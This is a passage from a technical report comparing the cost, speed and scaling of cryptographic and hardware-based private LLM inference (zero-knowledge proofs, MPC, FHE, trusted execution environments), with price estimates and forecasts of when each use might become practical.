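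Attention therefore takes about 13% of the time at 4,096 tokens and 48% at 16,384. The formula has three constants fitted to only three measurements, so a good fit doesn't by itself show that the formula is right. But Solberg also counted the table lookups, and by the same reasoning, attention accounts for 54% of them at 16,384 tokens.

At 32,768 tokens, the formula gives 19 minutes. Sable can't run that proof on its 96 GB GPU, because a single layer's intermediate values exceed the memory. A proof of eight 4,096-token sequences also runs out of memory.

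Models of the same size can have different proof times. Qwen3-32B has the same depth and width as Qwen2.5-32B but 64 query heads instead of 40. Its proof takes 1.32 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long at 16,384. The additional attention scores explain part of the increase.

### Proofs for models from 0.125 to 13 billion parameters

*zkLLMPoT* covers a wider range of sizes, with 14 models from four families and 512 tokens in each test. "PoT" stands for "proof of training", but the proof doesn't cover any training steps. The trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well that model predicts them. This takes one forward pass, so the timings are also relevant to inference.

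From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters grows 104-fold, while the proving time grows only 8.3-fold, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds on an A100. Proving time grows more slowly mainly because of softmax, which takes 56 to 64% of it in the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The work for softmax depends on the number of layers and heads. Typical models at the two ends of the range have 12 layers of 12 heads and 40 layers of 40 heads, an 11-fold increase in the total number of heads. The number of heads also explains why Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 12 per layer, takes 42.4 seconds, while the slightly smaller OPT-1.3B, with 32 per layer, takes 58.8.

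The researchers calculated these times by adding up the times for individual operations, rather than by timing complete proofs. They timed the operations on synthetic data and estimated some of the nonlinear ones from curves. The slow growth should not continue indefinitely, because multiplications by weights grow faster than softmax and will eventually take most of the time.

Committing to the weights is done once and takes time proportional to the number of parameters, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion. At that rate, a 405B model would take 14 to 16 hours. Anthropic's FlashProve takes 39 minutes for 400 billion parameters, though on a newer GPU, so a different commitment scheme can make this step much faster.

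### The plateau at 13 billion parameters

Das and colleagues traced the largest model that anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection, year by year. Iron reached 0.34 billion parameters in 2022, PUMA 7 billion in 2023 and SIGMA 13 billion in 2024. SIGMA's was still the largest in July 2026, when they stopped collecting papers, although public models had by then passed a trillion parameters. Newer systems for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, mostly ran models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

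The three records involve different kinds of protection. Iron needs only a client and a server, PUMA needs three parties, and SIGMA's result relies on a dealer and excludes preprocessing. Restricting the comparison to any one set of conditions would leave the record unchanged or lower it. The audit excludes FLUTE's 70-billion-parameter result because FLUTE encrypts only part of the model.

Model size has plateaued, but speed has improved greatly. Bel-0 and TurboFHE both appeared after the audit's cut-off and stayed at 8 billion parameters. The audit covers only systems that run the model under MPC, FHE or a similar protocol. FlashProve runs the model unencrypted and then proves the result, so its 400 billion parameters don't count towards the record.

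### Projections to 70 and 405 billion parameters

To estimate the cost for larger models, Das and colleagues collected 256 measurements from 20 systems. If a paper gave results for several model sizes, they fitted a power law, cost ∝ P^β, where P is the number of parameters. If it gave only one large size, they assumed that computation grows with P and traffic between the parties with √P.

| System and quantity | Published, 7–13B | Projected, 70B | Projected, 405B |
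|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, online time per pass | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
| SIGMA, keys per query | 255–419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
| PUMA, time per later token | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee, time per token | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| NEXUS, time per token, amortised over 32 inputs | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| NEXUS, time per token, one input | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

The SIGMA projections have the best support. A curve fitted to SIGMA's models of up to 7 billion parameters predicted the time, traffic and key size of the 13-billion-parameter model to within 8%. The exponents are also close to the two-thirds expected when nonlinear steps dominate and depth and width grow together. The projected times imply a β of about 0.66, and the fitted value for keys is 0.72.

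The √P rule for traffic looks too optimistic, because it would hold only if larger models got wider but not deeper. Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters have 32 layers, while the 70B model has 80. The number of layers times the width is five times as large for the 70B model, so scaling BumbleBee's 5.6 GB per token by that product gives 28 GB, compared with the audit's 18 GB. The same method gives 88 GB for a 405B model instead of 43 GB.

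The projections also assume a fixed prompt length, and they can't account for sudden changes, such as when a model no longer fits in memory or needs a larger ring degree. Das and colleagues test exponents from 0.8 to 1.2 and present the results as orders of magnitude.

Under FHE, the projected running time of a large model depends more on which system the estimate starts from than on how quickly time grows with model size. NEXUS takes 28 minutes per token for one input, while Bel-0 takes 0.6 seconds, about 2,800 times less, though on much newer GPUs. Multiplying Bel-0's time by 5 to 10 for a 70B model gives 3 to 6 seconds per token, compared with the audit's four hours. This assumes the larger model's weights and cache fit in GPU memory, which may be the harder requirement. Belfort is aiming for 27 and 70 billion parameters with its next two generations but has not yet demonstrated either.

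Function secret sharing has changed much less since the audit's measurements. For Llama 3.1 8B, FuseFSS's keys are only about 9% smaller than SIGMA's. Sending 1.4 TB of keys over the audit's assumed 9.4 Gbit/s connection would take 20 minutes, ten times as long as the online phase.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models reduce computation by using only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, and an ordinary server runs only the eight that the router picks.

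When a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts runs under encryption, the server must not learn which eight the router picked for a token, because the choice depends on the token and could reveal something about it. The simplest solution is to run all 128 experts and multiply the unwanted results by encrypted zeros. This takes 16 times as much expert computation as the ordinary model, so the design loses the advantage of running only eight experts per token.

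CryptoMoE hides which experts the router chooses by balancing the load between them. This generally means giving every expert the same number of places for tokens, whatever the prompt. With 128 tokens and eight choices each, the router makes 1,024 choices, an average of eight for each of 128 experts. If every expert has exactly eight places, the total work is the same as without encryption. But if the router assigns 20 tokens to the same expert, 12 of them must use another expert or skip that choice, which can change the answer. Giving each expert 16 places reduces that risk but doubles the work.

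Balancing can't help much when a single user's answer arrives one token at a time. All 128 experts must still appear to receive something, so the server again does 16 times the work. SecMoE instead uses "select-then-compute", in which the parties first select the experts' weights in secret and then run only eight experts. However, those weights are now secret too, which makes every multiplication take more work.

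Das and colleagues report that CryptoMoE has run a model with 16.4 billion parameters, but they don't count it as breaking the 13-billion record because only about 2.8 billion are active for each token. The total parameter count is a poor guide to the cost of such a model unless the paper also explains how the system hides the routing.

A prover can see the routing, so it proves only the router's choice and the experts that the model used. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as the dense Qwen3-32B, but Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens takes only 30% less time (84.7 seconds instead of 121.8). Attention doesn't shrink with the number of active experts, and the prover still has to open the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights. Proving four sequences together lets them share the work on the weights, which raises the time saving to 63%.

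### Many users on the same hardware

Ordinary services are cheap largely because users share the hardware. In Solberg's tests, a conventional 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B generated 25 tokens per second for one user and a total of 542 for 32 users on the same GPU, mainly because the GPU can read the weights from memory once for all 32.

When users have separate keys under FHE, serving them together saves memory traffic and encoding but almost no arithmetic. The encoded weights don't depend on any encryption key, so the server can load a piece of a weight matrix once and multiply it by each user's ciphertext. Users can also share the cached attention keys and values for a public prompt prefix. But the server can't put two users' data in the same ciphertext, and it has to do every rotation and bootstrap separately for each user.

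Evaluation keys further limit how many users can share a GPU. Bel-0 needs 45 GB of them for each secret key, so four users' keys would fill nearly all the memory of a B200. The server could keep other users' keys in main memory and load a set in about 0.7 seconds when a request arrives. That delay is short for an answer that takes a minute, but too long to repeat for every token. Keys for a thousand users would take up 45 TB of storage. Belfort also offers one key per organisation instead of one per user. All of a hospital's staff could then share a set, but anyone with the hospital's secret key could decrypt everyone else's requests.

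Belfort estimates that several Bel-0 users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar. At an assumed $5 an hour for a B200, that is 3.9 tokens per second, about 18 times what each of Bel-0's eight GPUs contributes today. Some of that gain is plausible even without shared ciphertexts, because splitting one request over eight GPUs wasted about half their time in tests by You and colleagues. The rest has yet to be demonstrated with separate keys.

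MPC servers can combine requests from different users more easily, because secret shares aren't tied to a particular user's key. Two servers can send the messages for many users together and wait for each round only once. But in hybrids such as EncFormer, each client is one of the parties and has to run its own protocol with the server. Function secret sharing also needs new keys for every request. These keys take up 160 GB for a 64-token prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, so a 1 GB/s connection can deliver enough for only 540 prompts a day.

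With proofs, all users can rely on the same commitment to the weights, and combining requests saves more time. Proving four 4,096-token sequences together in Sable takes 63 seconds per sequence instead of 92.5. But everyone who checks the proof can see all four prompts, so a provider can't combine the hospital's records with another customer's. Solberg says proofs covering several customers will need zero knowledge, which Sable doesn't yet have.

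## What protected inference costs to buy, and when it might become practical

Bel-0 produces about 6,100 tokens an hour on eight B200 GPUs. At recent rental prices, that is roughly $10,000 per million tokens, compared with about 18 cents for the same model without encryption. A proof of inference adds about $16 per million tokens.

### The price of a million tokens

GPU rental prices rose during 2026. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) cites the price tracker Ornn for a B200 peak of $6.11 an hour on 30 May. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $9.52 on 28 November. The two indices may not be comparable, but TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* also reports that spot prices rose 28% between May and November.

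Eight B200s rented at $8 an hour each, a price between those two, cost $64 an hour. At that rate, Bel-0's tokens cost about $10,500 per million, and a 100-token answer costs $1.12. A million tokens would cost $8,000 at the lower rental price and $12,400 at the higher one.

Much of this cost comes from serving one request at a time. Belfort plans to let several users share each GPU in 2027 and estimates 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $360 per million tokens. If a GPU costs $8 an hour, it would have to produce 6.2 tokens per second to meet that estimate, 29 times what each of Bel-0's GPUs produces now.

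Faisal gives Belfort's figure of 5.6 million tokens per dollar for the unprotected model. He says encryption is more than 600 times as expensive, but dividing 5.6 million by 2,800 gives a factor of 2,000. Bel-0 as it runs today costs nearly 60,000 times as much as the unprotected model.

Cheaper GPUs can process an encrypted prompt for slightly less money, but they take longer. Solberg's price for a Sable proof implies a rental rate of about $2.50 an hour for an RTX PRO 6000. At that rate, the 85.3 seconds You et al. needed to process a 128-token prompt on that GPU would cost about 6 cents. Bel-0 takes 4.8 seconds and costs 8.5 cents.

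Solberg prices a proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, or $16 per million tokens. Proving four such requests together would reduce that to about $11. Both per-million prices count prompt tokens as well as answer tokens. If only 512 of the 4,096 tokens are the answer, the 6.4-cent proof adds $125 per million answer tokens.

In a busy service, the same request takes about 2.3 seconds of GPU time without a proof, which costs 39 cents per million tokens at the same rental rate. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* provides a rough check. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, and SemiAnalysis measured a serving cost of 14 cents per million tokens, including prompt tokens, assuming an ownership cost of $1.95 per GPU-hour. At $8 per GPU-hour, the serving cost would be 57 cents.

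FlashProve's price depends on what the customer wants to check. Renting an H100 costs $2.74 an hour in a transaction index and $3.53 in a sample of advertised prices, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At these rates and 111 tokens per second, FlashProve costs $7 to $9 per million tokens. But fully checking a 96-token answer, which takes four batches by default, would cost 68 to 87 cents.

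| Service | Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.18 | Not stated |
| Bel-0 today | Llama 3.1 8B | $10,500 | Answer |
| Bel-0 with several users, estimated | Llama 3.1 8B | $360 | Not stated |
| Unprotected | Qwen2.5-32B | $0.39 | Prompt and answer |
| Sable, proof only | Qwen2.5-32B | $16 | Prompt and answer |
| FlashProve, proof only | Llama 4 Maverick | $7–9 | All tokens in each window |

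With MPC, data transfer can cost more than the GPUs. FuseFSS needs 160 GB of keys for a 64-token prompt to Llama 3.1 8B. If two cloud companies ran the servers and transfer cost one cent per gigabyte, sending the keys alone would add $1.60 per prompt.

### Running a model in-house

The model that Bel-0 protects needs 16 GB of memory for its weights, so a hospital could run it on a single consumer GPU. The hospital could also run a larger model, since an RTX PRO 6000 can serve Qwen2.5-32B at 542 tokens per second to 32 users.

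At $2.50 an hour, that GPU costs $60 a day whether or not anyone uses it. At Bel-0's current price, $60 would buy about 5,700 encrypted tokens, enough for 11 summaries of 500 tokens. At Belfort's estimated multi-user price, it would buy 167,000 tokens, which the hospital's own GPU could generate in about five minutes. This comparison leaves out the hospital's staff and maintenance costs, but the model on its GPU is also four times the size of the encrypted one.

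Encryption is therefore more attractive to an organisation that makes few requests or can't run a server. It could also give customers private access to a model whose weights they can't obtain, but only if the model's owner offers an encrypted service.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment adds far less to the price because the model runs on unencrypted data inside isolated hardware. Biderman, Narayan and Ré tested this in *Mind the Trust Gap*, using an Nvidia H100 GPU and an AMD processor, both in confidential mode. Before sending a prompt, the client checks signed reports from the two chips and compares the software's fingerprint with a published one. The client and the protected environment agree on a fresh encryption key. The environment decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

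The GPU computes at its normal speed, but the system must encrypt all data passing between it and the CPU. This slows small models more, because they spend less time computing between transfers. Across batches of 1 to 128 requests, throughput fell by an average of 22% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. With the larger model and a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, latency rose by less than 1%. Checking the hardware added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat.

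The user has to trust Nvidia, AMD and their firmware. Biderman and colleagues wanted to avoid trusting the cloud provider or data centre operator, but their demonstration still required trust in Microsoft's Azure, which ran the virtual machine on closed-source software. They describe their code as an unaudited prototype.

Physical attacks are a serious problem for this approach because the operator has access to the machine. In autumn 2025, researchers demonstrated Battering RAM, a circuit costing about $50 that sits between a processor and its memory. It broke the protections of Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. A few weeks later, another team presented TEE.fail, which works on newer DDR5 servers and needs less than $1,000 of equipment.

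TEE.fail exploits the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker who records the traffic can use repetitions to work out secret values. The researchers extracted the keys that sign Intel's hardware reports. An operator with such a key could present a valid report for a machine that doesn't protect the data. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's confidential GPU mode.

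Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. The hospital must therefore rely on locked server rooms and the operator's honesty, and avoiding that reliance is one reason to use cryptography. Still, opening a server and fitting a circuit is much harder than reading a log file, so the hardware offers some protection against curious staff and remote intruders.

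Companies already sell such services. Lim and colleagues name Duality Technologies, NEAR.AI and Tinfoil as companies using secure hardware. Semafor's *Startups bet on encrypted AI to win over privacy-wary users* describes NEAR's version, which encrypts the prompt on the user's device and decrypts it inside Nvidia or Intel hardware.

### Small encrypted models

Homomorphic encryption is already fast enough for some much smaller tasks. Google's HEIR is a compiler that converts ordinary programs, including trained models, into programs that run on encrypted data. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, gives these times for four public examples, each on one CPU thread:

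| Example | Encrypted inference |
|---|---|
| Credit-card fraud detector | 2 seconds |
| Detector of unusual network traffic | 30 seconds |
| Recommender | 5 minutes |
| Spoken keyword detector | 20 minutes |

The fraud detector has three small layers and takes 82 numbers as input. An encrypted check takes two seconds, which may be acceptable even though it is about 4,000 times as long as the half millisecond an unencrypted check needs. At an assumed five cents per CPU core-hour, a dollar would pay for about 36,000 encrypted checks. The input fits in one ciphertext and the computation needs no bootstrapping, so the example avoids most of what makes encrypted language models slow.

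GPUs help here too. Kun says colleagues have run the recommender in about half a second on a GPU similar to an H100, which is 50 times as long as the unencrypted version takes on a CPU. The examples are demonstrations for developers rather than services that Google sells.

Apple has used homomorphic encryption in iPhone features since 2024. Live Caller ID Lookup lets a phone look up an unknown number on a server without revealing the number to the server. Enhanced Visual Search recognises landmarks in photos. The phone runs a small neural network on part of the photo and encrypts the resulting vector, which the server compares with vectors for known landmarks. The server mostly does multiplication and addition, with no softmax or long chain of layers.

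Apple doesn't use this method for its larger AI functions. Semafor reports that these run on the device if they are small enough, and otherwise on servers where Apple says it neither stores nor views the data.

### What each use would require

Whether a system is practical depends on how long the user can wait and how much the result is worth. The required speeds and prices below are rough judgements, and the current figures are based on a price of $8 an hour for a B200.

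| Use | Required | Today | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 128-token notes overnight | 3,000 a night at 1 cent each | 3,500 a night at 18 cents each | 18 times cheaper |
| Summarise 4,096-token records overnight | 10 cents each | About $4.90 each, if Bel-0 accepted them | 50 times cheaper |
| Live chat | 10 tokens per second at $10 per million | 1.7 tokens per second at $10,500 | 6 times faster, 1,000 times cheaper |
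| Agent with a 100,000-token context | 50 tokens per second at $1 per million | Limit of 513 tokens | At least 30 times faster, 10,000 times cheaper |
| Audit of 300 answers by proof | One night, under $100 | 7.7 hours, $19 | None |
| Proof with every answer | No more than the answer itself costs | About 40 times that | 40 times cheaper |

Price matters more than speed for overnight work because an operator can add machines. Belfort recommends Bel-0 for such work, for example classifying documents or extracting fields. A ten-token label takes about ten seconds, so one system can already label thousands of short notes in a night.

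The estimate for full medical records assumes that a prompt 32 times as long takes 32 times as long to process and that a 200-token summary takes two minutes. The real cost would be higher because the computation needed for attention grows faster than prompt length.

Live chat has to produce text faster than people read it, and ten tokens per second is roughly twice normal reading speed. At ten dollars per million tokens, which is more than 50 times the unprotected price, a 5,000-token conversation would cost only five cents. Agents need a lower price because they can use millions of tokens on one job. They also tend to need a more capable model than Llama 3.1 8B. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the improvement still needed would be at least five times as large.

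An auditor can request proofs for a random sample of a provider's answers. A sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on 1% of its answers. Proving those 300 with Sable would take one GPU less than eight hours and cost $19.

### How quickly the cost has fallen

The most useful measurements of progress change one thing at a time:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Time before and after | Gain |
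|---|---|---|---|
| Software | BERT-base, THOR's method, one A100 | 602 s to 24.6 s | 24.5 times |
| Algorithms | Llama 3 8B prefill, one H100, same compiler | 340 s to 94.5 s | 3.6 times |
| GPU generation, A100 to H100 | BERT-base, same method and compiler | 24.6 s to 15.0 s | 1.6 times |
| Number of GPUs, 1 to 8 | BERT-base on H100s | 15.0 s to 4.94 s | 3.0 times |

THOR appeared in late 2024, so the software gain is about fivefold per year. Using eight H100s instead of one shortens the wait but raises the price, because the eight together use 2.6 times as much GPU time.

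The time for Llama prefill on eight B200s fell even faster, from 134 seconds with Cerium in December 2025 to 4.8 seconds with Bel-0 in November 2026, a factor of 28.

Gains of this size probably can't continue for long. Much of the improvement in software came from keeping the GPU busy, and developers can remove idle time only once. Bel-0 now uses about 4.7 seconds of GPU time per token. A thousandfold reduction would leave 4.7 milliseconds, but a single bootstrap takes 18.8 milliseconds on an H100. Besides better GPU programs, live chat at the price above therefore needs much faster bootstrapping, far fewer bootstraps or different hardware.

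### How the dates depend on the rate

If the price falls by the same factor every year, the number of years until a use becomes practical is

years = log(improvement needed) / log(improvement per year)

For live chat at five times per year, this gives log(1,000) / log(5), or 4.3 years. Counting from December 2026, the dates are:

| Use | 2 times per year | 5 times per year | 10 times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
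| Labelling short notes | 2031 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Summarising full records | 2032 | 2029 | 2028 |
| Proof with every answer | 2032 | 2029 | 2028 |
| Live chat | 2036 | 2031 | 2029 |
| Long-context agents | 2040 | 2032 | 2030 |

Sustained improvement of two to five times per year seems more likely than ten. That would make encrypted overnight work practical between 2028 and 2032 and live chat between 2031 and 2036. The dates for agents are the least certain, because nobody has shown encrypted inference with close to 100,000 private tokens.

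Belfort's multi-user service could make the encrypted uses practical sooner. If it achieves the full 29-fold gain in 2027, labelling short notes will meet the one-cent requirement immediately, and summarising full records will come close to meeting its own requirement. Live chat would need a further 36-fold reduction in cost, which would take until about 2030 if costs fall fivefold each year, or 2033 if they halve each year.

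With a 1.6-fold gain from new GPUs every two years and no other improvements, protected live chat would not become practical until the mid-2050s, even if each new generation rented for the same price as the last.

Rising rents also offset much of the savings from faster systems. Rents that increase 28% every six months rise 64% a year, so a system that doubled in speed annually would become only about 18% cheaper per token. TMTPost reports a smaller rise of 14% for two-year contracts, which suggests that the market doesn't expect spot prices to keep climbing this quickly. Higher rents also make unprotected inference more expensive, so they affect the absolute price of encrypted inference more than its price relative to ordinary inference.

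### Forecasts from companies and researchers

Belfort's target dates are more optimistic than most of these. De Poorter says the company will release Bel-1 in 2027, followed by dedicated hardware that should make encrypted AI cheaper than in-house models by 2029.

Faisal reports that Bel-1 will be Belfort's own 27-billion-parameter model, with fewer and wider layers. This design suits FHE because a model with twice the width needs only a quarter as many layers for the same number of weights. It then has half as many activation values to process and a much shorter sequence of bootstraps. Belfort has not yet shown that the model answers well.

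According to a project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, the planned chip is meant to reduce the time, cost and energy of FHE operations by a factor of 50 to 200 compared with Belfort's FPGA prototype, and by up to 2,000 compared with CPUs. Neither comparison is with the GPUs that Bel-0 uses. In earlier tests with GPT-2, a GPU was more than 200 times as fast as a CPU, so a 2,000-fold gain over CPUs might be only about tenfold over a GPU.

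Whether encryption can undercut in-house models by 2029 depends on how heavily the in-house hardware is used. If the chip cuts Belfort's estimated multi-user price tenfold, to $36 per million tokens, the hospital's $60-a-day GPU would be cheaper when run at full speed for more than about 50 minutes a day. Belfort could therefore meet its target for customers with light or irregular use but not for a busy hospital.

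Academic researchers have been more cautious. Lim and colleagues wrote in 2026, before Bel-0's release, that existing systems "remain far from practical deployment". That still holds for most uses, and Belfort itself says that Bel-0 is not a replacement for frontier models.

Bel-1 will be an early test of these forecasts. A conventional model with 27 billion parameters would need roughly 2.2 to 3.4 times as much encrypted computation per token as Llama 3.1 8B. If Bel-1 reaches five tokens per second on the same eight GPUs, Belfort will have improved its system by a factor of about 6 to 10 in a year, including any savings from the new design.
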